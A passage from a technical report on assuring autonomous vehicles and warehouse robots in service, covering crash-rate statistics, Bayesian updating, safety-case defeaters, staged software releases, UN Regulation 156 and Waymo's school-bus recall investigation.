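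Both the study and its method are too slow for continuous monitoring. The preprint came out in July 2026, 19 months after its data ended. Teoh and colleagues say that reading the reports one by one is unsustainable as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that the current data collection system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large-scale expansion.

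### Crash counts without miles

A growing fleet can have more crashes even if each car becomes safer. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its crash rate per mile fell.

Outsiders cannot do this calculation for most other companies. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and IIHS notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Engadget states that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their rollout in Austin, but comparing those rates requires Tesla's driverless mileage in the city.

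Suppose Tesla reports ten crashes in Austin, where human drivers have 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles. Its crash rate would be almost three times the human rate if its cars had driven 1 million miles, but 43% lower if they had driven 5 million. The ten crashes may also include scrapes that no human driver would report, and a supervisor in the car may have prevented other crashes. The crash count alone therefore doesn't show whether Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers or more dangerous.

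An incident rate can also be wrong because its denominator does not match its numerator. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles and compares this with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. It warns that the incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses, while the mileage covers only California.

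Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead because human statistics often count crashes, while a company counts each of its vehicles that was in one. Waymo illustrates this with national figures for 2022, which show 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet that drove exactly like the average human would look about 1.8 times as bad if someone compared its rate of crashed vehicles with the national crash rate.

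Analysts can compare types of crashes even without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does this for all companies that file reports. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, the cars may handle intersections relatively well, but the comparison doesn't measure how often they crash.

### Updating a rate with earlier experience

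The rule of three does not use what engineers knew before the first hour of operation. Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believed then, and updates it as data arrive. The gamma distribution is a convenient prior for a rate. It works like an earlier record of *a* injuries in *b* robot-hours, and its average is *a*/*b*. After *n* more injuries in *T* more robot-hours, the record becomes *a* + *n* injuries in *b* + *T* robot-hours.

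Suppose the same model of robot has worked at another site, and the engineers count that experience as one injury in 2 million robot-hours. The table shows what they would conclude about the warehouse fleet.

| Stage | Equivalent record | Average estimate, per million robot-hours | Probability that the rate is below one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before operation | 1 injury in 2.00 million robot-hours | 0.50 | 86% |
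| After a year without injury | 1 injury in 2.73 million robot-hours | 0.37 | 93% |
| After a year with one injury | 2 injuries in 2.73 million robot-hours | 0.73 | 76% |

If no injury occurs, the probability reaches 95% after 1.4 years rather than 4.1. The entire reduction comes from the 2 million robot-hours at the other site. If the engineers set *b* to zero, they need 3 million robot-hours again. If the aisles at the other site were wider, or people rarely walked in them, those hours are weaker evidence than the engineers assumed. The authority should therefore see the result both with and without the prior.

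Old data can also hide a recent change. Suppose the warehouse had 73 close stops in its first year and 14 in the following month. The combined rate is 1.1 per 10,000 robot-hours, only 10% above the baseline, although the latest month's rate was 133% above it. To notice such changes, the operator should keep a separate count for recent months or give older data less weight. Waymo's total has the same weakness. The company drove more than a third of its 271 million miles in the first half of 2026, but the earlier miles still dilute any recent change.

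### Estimating a learned component by situation

Using a single rate also means treating every hour as alike. A neural network that detects people may work well in daylight and badly in fog, and an average over both conditions doesn't show how well it works in either. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman makes a related criticism of company dashboards, arguing that aggregate safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual situations.

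*CUBICS* divides the ODD into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate Bayesian estimate for each. The data can come from a network that runs in "shadow mode", where its outputs are recorded but do not control the machine. If the network was right *r* times and wrong *s* times in a situation, the estimated probability of a correct result is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The method also gives an uncertainty score, 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2), which starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. When the situation is uncertain, the method divides each result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If there is an 80% chance that it is raining, a missed person adds 0.8 failures to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry-weather count.

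The researchers first simulated 5,000 results in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates came close to the true values. They then used a common type of object detector, YOLOv12, that had been trained on BDD100K, a public collection of driving images. They tested it on about 10,000 other images from the collection and counted how many of the people in them it found.

| Situation | People in the images | People found | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty score |
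|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The network detected only 5 of the 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, which hardly affects the average. Even with so few people, a 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 8% to 45%, well below the overall 65%. The interval would be wider if many of the 22 appeared in the same few images, because those results would not be independent.

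Recombining the estimates for each situation, weighted by how often it occurs, gives the same 65.3% but with 21 times the uncertainty, because the result includes the uncertainty about rare situations. The starting assumption, or prior, matters where evidence is scarce. Replacing a pessimistic prior with an optimistic one moved the estimate for fog from 21.7% to 28.3% but hardly changed the estimate for clear days.

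The experiment used stored images, not a vehicle in service. A distant, half-hidden pedestrian counted the same as one directly ahead, so 65% is not the chance of detecting someone in danger. The method weights old and new results equally and cannot produce estimates for situations that nobody has defined. Dividing situations more finely quickly leaves too little data for each, since ten conditions with two values each produce 1,024 situations.

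The warehouse operator can apply the same idea to a few situations chosen from the hazard analysis. Suppose 3 of the usual 6 close stops in a month occur near the new dock door, where robots spend only 2% of their time. The monthly total looks normal, but at the fleet's average rate the operator would expect 0.12 close stops there, and the chance of 3 or more is about 0.03%. If the analyst had searched 50 equally small areas, the chance of finding such a result somewhere would be about 1.3%, so it helps to name the suspect areas in advance.

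### Changing routes, missing reports and severity

An average can improve because the robots have moved to easier work, for example if the operator sends them into the quiet storage aisles more often in the second year than in the first.

| | First year: robot-hours | Close stops | Per 10,000 | Second year: robot-hours | Close stops | Per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy aisles | 360,000 | 60 | 1.67 | 144,000 | 36 | 2.50 |
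| Quiet aisles | 360,000 | 12 | 0.33 | 576,000 | 24 | 0.42 |
| Total | 720,000 | 72 | 1.00 | 720,000 | 60 | 0.83 |

Close stops fell by 17% overall, although the rate rose in both kinds of aisle. To remove the effect of the routes, the analyst applies the second year's rates to the first year's hours. That gives 105 close stops, 46% more than the first year's 72. This calculation requires the operator to record exposure by aisle, and ideally also by time of day and number of people present.

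Underreporting can bias a safety comparison in either direction. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, which makes driverless cars look worse by comparison than they are. Robots look safer than they are when a warehouse worker doesn't report an injury such as a bruised ankle. If staff report only half of all injuries, 3 million robot-hours without a reported injury support an upper limit of two injuries per million robot-hours. To support a limit of one, the operator needs 6 million robot-hours without a report, which takes 8.2 years. First-aid records and anonymous surveys can show how many injuries go unreported.

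Serious injuries need to be counted separately, because an injury total counts a bruise the same as a broken leg. But serious injuries are rarer, so their rate takes longer to estimate. If the warehouse safety case also allowed one serious injury per 10 million robot-hours, the fleet would have to run for 41 years without a serious injury to show it met that limit.

Injury counts also depend on how many people are present in a crash. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Of those 31 crashes, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 in which the car was occupied. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the company's miles in California now carry no passenger. Having fewer people in crashes is a benefit, but it does not show that the car drives better. Teoh and colleagues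 add that extra traffic from robotaxis could reduce or reverse that benefit.

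## Revising the safety case and releasing software changes

When the warehouse fleet records 14 close stops in a month instead of the expected 6, something has probably changed. The operator's next step is to find the claims in the safety case that depend on that count, and then decide whether the robots may keep running.

### From a breached indicator to a decision

The count of close stops bears on the claim that robots detect people and brake in time. An engineer starts with that claim, then checks what it relies on for causes and what relies on it for consequences. The claim relies on the scanner's range, the delay before braking, the braking rate and the habits of the staff. If the indicators for braking and for people in the robot lane are both within their limits, the doubt is mainly about detection and delay. The top claim, that the fleet stays within the limit of one injury per million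 robot-hours, relies in turn on robots detecting people and braking in time. Fourteen close stops therefore weaken the support for the top claim but do not show that it is false.

Engineers call a reason for doubting a claim a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) separates rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports it. The 14 close stops are a rebutting defeater. If the operator discovered that the scanner tests had used a different model of scanner, that would undercut the claim even in a month without close stops. New tests may be enough to restore an undercut claim, but a rebutted one usually requires a change to the robots or how people use them.

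| Decision | When it is justified | Example in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Keep operating | The breach has an explanation that leaves the claim intact, and someone has checked it | One worker caused ten of the stops by testing the brakes |
| Restrict | The claim is in doubt, but evidence supports it under narrower conditions | Robots slow to 1 m/s in the affected aisles |
| Stop | No restriction can keep the risk within the approved limit | A second injurious contact occurs within a million robot-hours |
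| Repair the argument | The robots are acceptably safe, but the case relies on outdated evidence | The site has a new floor, and engineers repeat the braking tests on it |

The operator can combine these. Slowing to 1 m/s cuts the braking distance of a robot with worn tyres from 0.87 m to 0.38 m, which gives the engineers time to look for the cause. The restriction needs an end date, because otherwise it becomes the normal way of working and the safety case no longer describes the site.

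*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) is about advanced AI models, but its rule for handling defeaters is useful here too. Assessors must refute each defeater or accept it as a residual doubt, and the top claim is unsupported until they have done so for all of them. Because new doubts appear after deployment, the paper recommends investigating the most significant ones first.

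### Tracking belief, disbelief and uncertainty

Some researchers want to calculate how much a breach weakens a claim. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, give each claim an opinion made up of three numbers that add up to 1. Belief (*b*) is the share of the evidence for the claim, disbelief (*d*) is the share against it, and uncertainty (*u*) is the share that remains open. After *r* observations in favour and *s* against,

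*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

*d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

*u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

With no observations, uncertainty is 1. To get a single probability, analysts normally add half of the uncertainty to the belief, which gives the same estimate that *CUBICS* uses.

Herd and colleagues use the example of a neural network that detects traffic cones at motorway construction sites. In tests before release, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so belief is 0.956, disbelief 0.043 and uncertainty 0.001. They then add some uncertainty by hand because the test images may not be representative. The calculation below leaves out this added uncertainty.

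During operation, a monitor examines the images in groups of ten. An image counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Suppose three images in a group are violations. The group's own opinion is 7/12 = 0.58 belief, 3/12 = 0.25 disbelief and 2/12 = 0.17 uncertainty. The update has two steps:

1. Add the new counts to the old ones. With 2,341 observations in favour and 109 against, belief hardly changes, from 0.956 to 0.955.
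2. Move part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the group's disbelief. If the share moved is simply 0.25, belief falls to 0.72 and disbelief rises to 0.28.

If a group has no violations, no penalty applies and belief rises slightly. Herd and colleagues want this asymmetry because a violation calls for a prompt response, while its absence is only weak evidence that all is well.

As a result, a belief of 0.72 works more like an alarm level and is not a 72% probability that the claim is true. It is also slow to reset, since under the same assumption about the penalty, the network would need about 11,500 more images without a violation to bring belief back to 0.95. The uncertainty that Herd and colleagues add by hand speeds up this recovery because it gives new evidence more weight.

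They tested the method in a driving simulator. Belief fell when violations accumulated and rose during a stretch without any. A short night scene left some uncertainty because it contained few images. The rule therefore behaves as designed, but the test does not show what level of safety a given belief corresponds to. The position of every cone is also known in the simulator, whereas a car on the road cannot count the cones it missed. The method treats successive groups of images as independent, although the same cones may appear in several of them.

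The threshold also matters, because a network that missed 40% of the cones in every image would never trigger a violation, and belief in a claim that rests on 96% detection would keep rising. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning. To avoid switching back and forth, they suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a minimum period, but this delays the response that the penalty was meant to speed up.

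### Accident probabilities and regenerated evidence

Denney and Pai update a claim by ordinary counting, without a penalty. In their taxiing example, four failures in ten operations lowered the safeguard's estimated reliability only from 0.75 to 0.71. With the same data, Herd and colleagues' rule, again with a simple proportional penalty, would lower belief from 0.71 to 0.45. An operator who wants an early warning may prefer the larger drop, but Denney and Pai's figure is more useful for estimating how likely an accident has become, because the operator can enter it in a risk model. Herd and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary.

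Denney and Pai also propose tracking the ratio of current to approved risk over time, since a steady rise suggests practical drift. The trend is probably more informative than their single threshold for the safeguard, which allows two failures in ten operations. A safeguard that works exactly 75% of the time would fail more than twice in 47% of ten-operation samples.

Abeywickrama and colleagues describe how to replace evidence that no longer holds. After a software update or a persistent alarm, engineers collect the altered models, monitoring logs, incident reports and reopened claims. They sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which to renew first based on each claim's recorded cost and importance for safety. Software can rerun an inexpensive proof, while people review the difficult or critical claims.

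| Approach | What new data change | Result | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herd and colleagues | Belief, disbelief and uncertainty in one claim | An early warning about that claim | Simulated scenarios with one detector |
| Denney and Pai | The reliability of safeguards and the frequency of causes | A new accident probability to compare with the approved one | Prototype with illustrative numbers |
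| Abeywickrama and colleagues | The status of claims and the evidence under them | A renewed argument and a list of outstanding work | Only the stage before deployment exists, for an illustrative nuclear inspection robot |

Automatic regeneration does not check whether the model of the robot used in a proof is accurate. If the real brakes are weaker than those in the model, the proof can still succeed when it is rerun.

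### Whether confidence can be a number

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve earlier ways of calculating confidence in a safety argument. It found cases in which nine of the twelve gave implausible results. Two of the other three lacked a worked example to reproduce, and the example for the third was unsuitable for building a counterexample.

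In one of their cases, a system with 21 hazards, they replaced the good evidence about one hazard with clear counterevidence. Calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, because the evidence about the other hazards masked the problem. They then merged 19 of the hazards into one without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and confidence fell to 0.079. With another technique, an analyst who has almost no trust in the completeness of the hazard list (0.1%) still arrives at 86% confidence that the system is safe, compared with 90% for an analyst who trusts the list almost completely.

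Graydon and Holloway found little evidence for the techniques. One team had compared its calculations with the judgements of 31 master's students. Another had asked 21 safety experts for their opinion, and 13 thought the technique would make assessments more accurate. Neither study compared the numbers with how safe real systems turned out to be. Graydon and Holloway suggest testing whether different analysts get similar results for the same argument, whether different but acceptable arguments for one system get similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

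Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, defend the use of numbers but give them a smaller role. Assessors first check the logic of the argument and settle every defeater, and only then calculate confidence. Strong evidence of an uncontrolled hazard would halt the assessment before any calculation, so good evidence about other hazards could not mask it. They also multiply confidence in the individual hazards by confidence that the hazard list is complete. With 90% for the hazards and 85% for the list, the result is 76.5%. With almost no confidence in the list, it is below 0.1%.

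Bloomfield and Rushby's answer to the problem of merged hazards is less convincing. When a claim divides into separate parts, they may average the confidence in each part. Parts at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if someone splits the stronger part into ten that each keep 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one. That is reasonable, but the calculation then depends on the assessor remembering to lower all ten figures.

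Bloomfield and Rushby also point out that words can mislead, as when American decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. But they also cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the seals in cold weather.

Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples better than the demand for validation, since a method can avoid absurd results without predicting accidents. *Certus* (2025) has the same limitation. It is a language that expresses confidence as fuzzy sets, which allow degrees of membership, and checks each calculation against 12 rules for handling defeaters. Those checks can make the calculation consistent, but they cannot show that its result is accurate. Denney and Pai's estimates are easier to test because an operator can predict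 how often a safeguard will fail and later count the failures, but has nothing comparable to count for a belief of 0.72.

*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that practitioners widely use defeaters to reduce bias, but regard formal confidence assessment as extra work. The warehouse operator could sensibly use a confidence score to decide which claim an engineer should examine first. A person must still judge whether the indicator tests the claim, whether the proposed explanation fits the records, whether a restriction acts on the cause, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to make a case look more rigorous than it is. It recommends recording the reasoning behind every defeater, especially when someone dismisses one, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning later.

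### Tracing a change through the case

Suppose engineers find that some of the close stops involved crouching workers whom the neural network mistook for pallets. The manufacturer retrains the network with more images of crouching people and prepares a new release. Before testing it, the engineers carry out a change impact analysis, in which they go through the safety case and identify which evidence the change could affect.

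| Existing evidence | Status for the new release | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Braking tests on a dry floor | Valid, because the brakes, tyres and top speed are the same | None |
| Delay between scan and braking | Uncertain, because the new network may take longer | Measure it again on a fully loaded computer |
| Detection tests | Invalid, because they tested the old network | Repeat them, with more crouching workers |
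| Alarm limits for the monitor of the network's internal values | Invalid, because retraining changes those values | Set new limits and test them |
| A year of operating records | Valid for the brakes and walkways, uncertain for detection | Decide separately for each claim |

The fourth row is easy to miss because nobody has edited the monitor. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) gives a similar example of engineers evaluating a test oracle, the tool that decides whether a test has passed, against a previous version of the system. The old result may be accurate but still not support the claim about the new version.

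Engineers can overestimate or underestimate how much a software change affects the safety case. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey which found that impact analyses tend to be too pessimistic. If engineers discard evidence that still holds, every update becomes expensive, and the manufacturer may put off useful corrections. Missing an effect of the change is more dangerous. For example, an engineer who assumes that better pallet recognition is irrelevant to braking will not notice that it delays the brakes by a tenth of a second.

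How much of the system engineers must reanalyze depends on the kind of change. With hand-written software, they can often trace which functions use the altered code. Retraining a network to detect crouching workers can change its output for any image, including those without crouching workers, so engineers should repeat all of the detection tests.

When the operator widens the ODD, the existing evidence no longer covers all the operating conditions, even if the software is unchanged. Suppose the robots will enter a loading dock with a damp floor, where they slow at only 0.8 m/s². From 1.5 m/s they would need 1.41 m to stop, almost twice the 0.75 m in the original tests. Limiting their speed to 1.1 m/s in the dock would reduce this to 0.76 m. The engineers would still need new evidence that the robots detect people there, for instance in wet-weather clothing or against bright daylight.

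### Tests and shadow running

Regression tests check whether a change has damaged something that used to work. The warehouse operator's recorded clips suit these tests well, particularly clips of earlier close stops. Suppose the old network misses 40 of 2,000 people in the clips and the new one misses 30. The total has improved, but it may be that the new network detects 22 of those 40 and misses 12 people whom the old one detected. The engineers should look at those 12 individually. If most of them are carrying large boxes, the retraining has introduced a new hazard in place of the old one.

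Engineers need a simulation in which people and robots respond to each other, because a recorded clip cannot show how a person would have reacted if the robot had moved differently. They also need trials with a real robot to check that the simulated braking and delays are realistic.

In shadow running, the new software receives live data on a working robot while the old software stays in control. The engineers compare what the new version would have done with what the old one did. At the usual rate, people step into the robot lane about 1,800 times a month across the fleet, which provides far more comparisons than a count of close stops. But if both versions miss the same person, their outputs agree and the comparison doesn't reveal the miss. The ceiling cameras provide an independent check. If they cover a tenth of the crossings and the new network misses none of those 180 people, the rule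 of three gives an upper bound of about 1.7% on its miss rate.

Like recorded clips, shadow running cannot show how people respond to the new software, because that software does not move the robot. If both versions run on the same computer, the extra load may slow either of them down, so engineers have to measure the delay again once the new version runs alone.

### Staged release

The next step is to let the new version control a few robots. Suppose the operator installs it on ten robots for 30 days. They accumulate 6,000 robot-hours, in which the baseline rate would produce 0.6 close stops on average. The operator decides to halt the release if there are three or more. The chance of a false alarm is

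1 − exp(−0.6) × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6²/2) = 2.3%.

If the new version doubles the rate of close stops, the expected number rises to 1.2, and the chance of three or more is

1 − exp(−1.2) × (1 + 1.2 + 1.2²/2) = 12%.

The trial would therefore miss a doubled rate 88% of the time. A month with no close stops gives little reassurance, because it has a 55% chance of occurring at the baseline rate and a 30% chance at the doubled rate. The table compares this trial with larger ones.

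| Robots with the new version for 30 days | Close stops expected at baseline | Alarm at | False alarm | Detects a doubled rate | Detects a fivefold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 3 | 2% | 12% | 58% |
| 30 | 1.8 | 5 | 4% | 29% | 95% |
| 100 | 6 | 12 | 2% | 54% | Over 99.9% |

Even with data from the whole fleet, an alarm set at 12 detects a doubled rate only 54% of the time. Setting it at 10, the operator's usual trigger, raises detection to 76% but also raises false alarms to 8%. Ten robots would need 300 days to collect the 60,000 robot-hours that the fleet collects in a month, and by then the manufacturer would probably have another release ready.

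A small first stage is still worthwhile because it limits the harm. If the rate doubles, ten robots would have 0.6 additional close stops in the month, compared with 6 for the whole fleet. At the assumed ratio of one injury to 200 close stops, that is 0.003 additional injuries compared with 0.03. The small stage also has a 94% chance of detecting a fault serious enough to raise the rate tenfold.

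To learn more from the same 30 days, the operator can measure something that happens more often. The ten robots encounter about 180 people in their lane. If the robots slow down for all of them, the operator gets 180 measurements of the delay before braking. With a standard deviation of 30 ms, the average is accurate to about 2 ms, so a 10 ms increase would be clear. This method detects only problems that somebody has thought to measure. For example, the delay data would not show that a network fails to notice certain people.

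The operator should choose the ten robots for the new version at random, let them work in all aisles and shifts, and compare them with the other 90 during the same month. If the site manager tries the new version only in the quiet storage aisles, it will look safer than it is. Every record should include the software version, because the site is running two at once.

The operator should write down the stop criteria before the first robot receives the update, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. They might be:

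- one injurious contact, whatever the apparent cause;
- three close stops among the ten robots within 30 days;
- an average delay before braking that is 10 ms longer than in the old version;
- any robot on which a runtime monitor or the recorder fails to start.

If one of these occurs, the operator rolls the robots back to the previous version. Someone should rehearse the rollback beforehand, since the old software may not be able to read a map or settings file that the new version has changed. Robots should install either version only while parked and out of use. Rolling back also restores the fault that prompted the release, so here the operator would have to reinstate the speed cap along with the old network.

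### Software updates under UN Regulation No. 156

UN Regulation No. 156 makes managing updates a legal duty for manufacturers of cars, lorries, buses, trailers and tractors that permit software updates. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). To obtain type approval, a manufacturer needs a software update management system, an organised set of procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. According to the software company itemis, the manufacturer must assess whether each update affects the existing approval or requires an extension. This includes updates that a workshop installs by cable, and would also include an update that carries out a recall.

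The regulation links software to approvals through an RXSWIN (RX software identification number). In UL's example, the number for steering software starts with "RX79", after UN Regulation No. 79 on steering, followed by the manufacturer's own number for that version. The manufacturer must be able to show at any time which software versions belong to an RXSWIN. UL adds that it must be possible to restore the previous state if an update fails or is interrupted. Both companies sell products or services in this field, so their summaries are useful as a guide to the regulation but are not a neutral account of how well it works.

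The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2025) describes a proposal for certificates to name the version of the regulation they cover, because new amendments may require manufacturers to change their management systems. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises one interpretation of those amendments, in which every type approval assessed during an update needs its own RXSWIN unless the manufacturer plans no updates for that system. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN task force was still discussing how to apply RXSWINs across the regulations in April 2026.

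Regulation No. 156 does not cover warehouse robots, but the operator can apply the same idea. If each robot reports one identifier for its detection software and another for its braking software, an engineer who finds a fault can immediately list the affected robots and safety-case claims.

### AssuranceOps

Teams that maintain machine-learning systems already automate much of their release work, which is called machine learning operations (MLOps). DNV's *AssuranceOps* lists trial releases to a small group, monitoring for changes in the data, and rollback among the usual features of MLOps. DNV proposes connecting the assurance case to this process. Whenever the system changes, monitoring detects a problem, or new evidence arrives, the team would check which claims are affected, what it must verify again, and what evidence it can reuse.

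DNV's example is a camera system that helps a ship detect obstacles. A new port may contain unfamiliar objects, or a worn sensor may produce poorer images, even if nobody has changed the model. Under AssuranceOps, either event would prompt a review of the claim that the ship can navigate safely. DNV expects that dividing the case into modules will avoid costly recertification of the whole system, but it gives no measurements of the saving. DNV also has a commercial interest, since it provides assurance services and bases the proposal on its own recommended practice, DNV-RP-0671.

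Independent research supports the aim more than any finished method. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* reviews 44 studies and describes release systems that automatically block an update if the model misses a safety threshold or lacks a verifiable record of its origin. However, few of the studies evaluate such mechanisms in realistic production settings, and the mechanisms rarely connect operational data to the evidence and the people responsible for it. The warehouse operator could similarly block robots from accepting a release without a signed impact analysis. The software can verify the signature, but another engineer has to check whether the analysis missed a claim.

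## Investigating failures found in service

Some faults pass every check before release and first show up as an incident. The operator then has to limit the harm, find the cause and show that the correction works. In the warehouse, an investigation into the rise in close stops would go through eight steps:

1. Detect the problem. The count of close stops reaches its trigger, or a worker reports that a robot nearly hit her.
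2. Contain it. The operator slows the robots, closes an aisle to them or stops the fleet.
3. Preserve the data. Someone suspends the 90-day deletion of clips and copies the logs, maps and software versions before an update or rollback overwrites them.
4. Reconstruct the event. Engineers put the records in order, rerun the software on the recorded scans and change one thing at a time until the fault disappears.
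5. Search the fleet's records for similar events.
6. Correct the software, the machine or the way people use it.
7. Verify in service that the correction works.
8. Close the investigation. The safety manager records the cause, updates the safety case and lifts the restrictions.

Containment starts before anyone knows the cause, so it usually has to be broader than the eventual correction. The search in step 5 should cover both the harmful outcome and the suspected cause. If engineers look for every unexplained close stop as well as for crouching workers whom the network labelled as pallets, they may find robots whose planners were slow.

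Verification tends to take longest. Suppose the ceiling cameras record robots meeting ten crouching workers a week, and the old network missed one in five. If the new network misses nobody for two weeks, it is almost certainly better, because the old one had only about a 1% chance of doing the same (0.8²⁰). But to show that the new network misses fewer than one in 50, the operator needs about 150 encounters without a miss (by the rule of three), which would take 15 weeks. An operator who lifts the speed cap after two weeks has not yet shown that the fix is good enough.

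Robotaxi recalls provide the best-documented investigations of this kind. A software recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and it does not require the cars to visit a workshop. Waymo does not publish its full safety case, so the failed assumptions described below are inferences from what its cars did.

### Waymo and school buses

American traffic laws generally require drivers to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early.

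Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has features that keep a car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly register that it was in the way and drive on to clear the road. The features predated the release and had not caused this behaviour before. The failed assumption was that making way for a vehicle would never take priority over waiting for a school bus. An impact analysis limited to prediction could easily have missed this problem.

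| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then drives on |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to issue a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles |
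| 20 November | Austin's school district reports 19 violations since the start of the school year |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a stopped bus in Austin |
| November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

It is unclear whether Waymo noticed the failure before the media reported it. Waymo told NHTSA that its field monitoring identified the event of 22 September. NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* dates that incident to the same day. The two may well be the same event, but Waymo does not say when its monitoring flagged it.

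People outside Waymo did most to reveal the scale of the problem. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably had other such incidents. The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school district to check its bus camera footage. The district's assistant police chief told FOX 7 Austin, in *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, that none of the district's bus drivers had reported the problem. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in how often its cars passed buses with the stop arm out. That rate was a useful indicator, but the new release was already running across the fleet by then.

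Waymo's recall report describes no restriction on driving near school buses while the engineers worked on the fix. The last car received the fix 56 days after the first known event. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), demanded that the cars stay off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. One car had passed a bus while a student was still in the road. Four days after the letter, Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed the fix was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

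The district asked Waymo for a pause of about eight hours a day, in one city, until someone could show that the fix worked. Containment is meant to provide this kind of temporary limit. Waymo could point out that no car had hit anyone and that its sensors still worked while a car passed a bus, and its Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass stopped school buses. Even so, the later violations suggest the district was right to ask for the pause.

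### Whether the school-bus fix held

Five of the 19 violations happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place. These are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. An investigator would need the software version of each car involved to tell whether the fix had failed.

This does not explain the later violations. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reports one on 19 December. By mid-January the district had counted 24 in total, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That is five more than in the November letter, over roughly five school weeks, excluding holidays. If the earlier average of 1.5 a week had continued, the expected number would be about 7.5, with a 24% chance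 of five or fewer.

Waymo told The Independent that it had seen "material improvement" since the update. It may have had better evidence than the district's count. In January its chief safety officer said that the cars safely navigate thousands of school-bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). The share of school-bus encounters that ended in a violation, before and after the update, would be much better evidence of whether it worked than a count from one city.

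The violation on 12 January had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

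The November fix could not have prevented this incident, because the software had not prioritized another vehicle's progress over the bus. This time the failed assumption was that a remote assistant would answer correctly. Investigators would find such a case by searching for every car that passed a stopped bus, but would miss it if they searched only for the first cause. They would also need the image that the assistant saw.

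NHTSA opened its inquiry into the fix in November 2026. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

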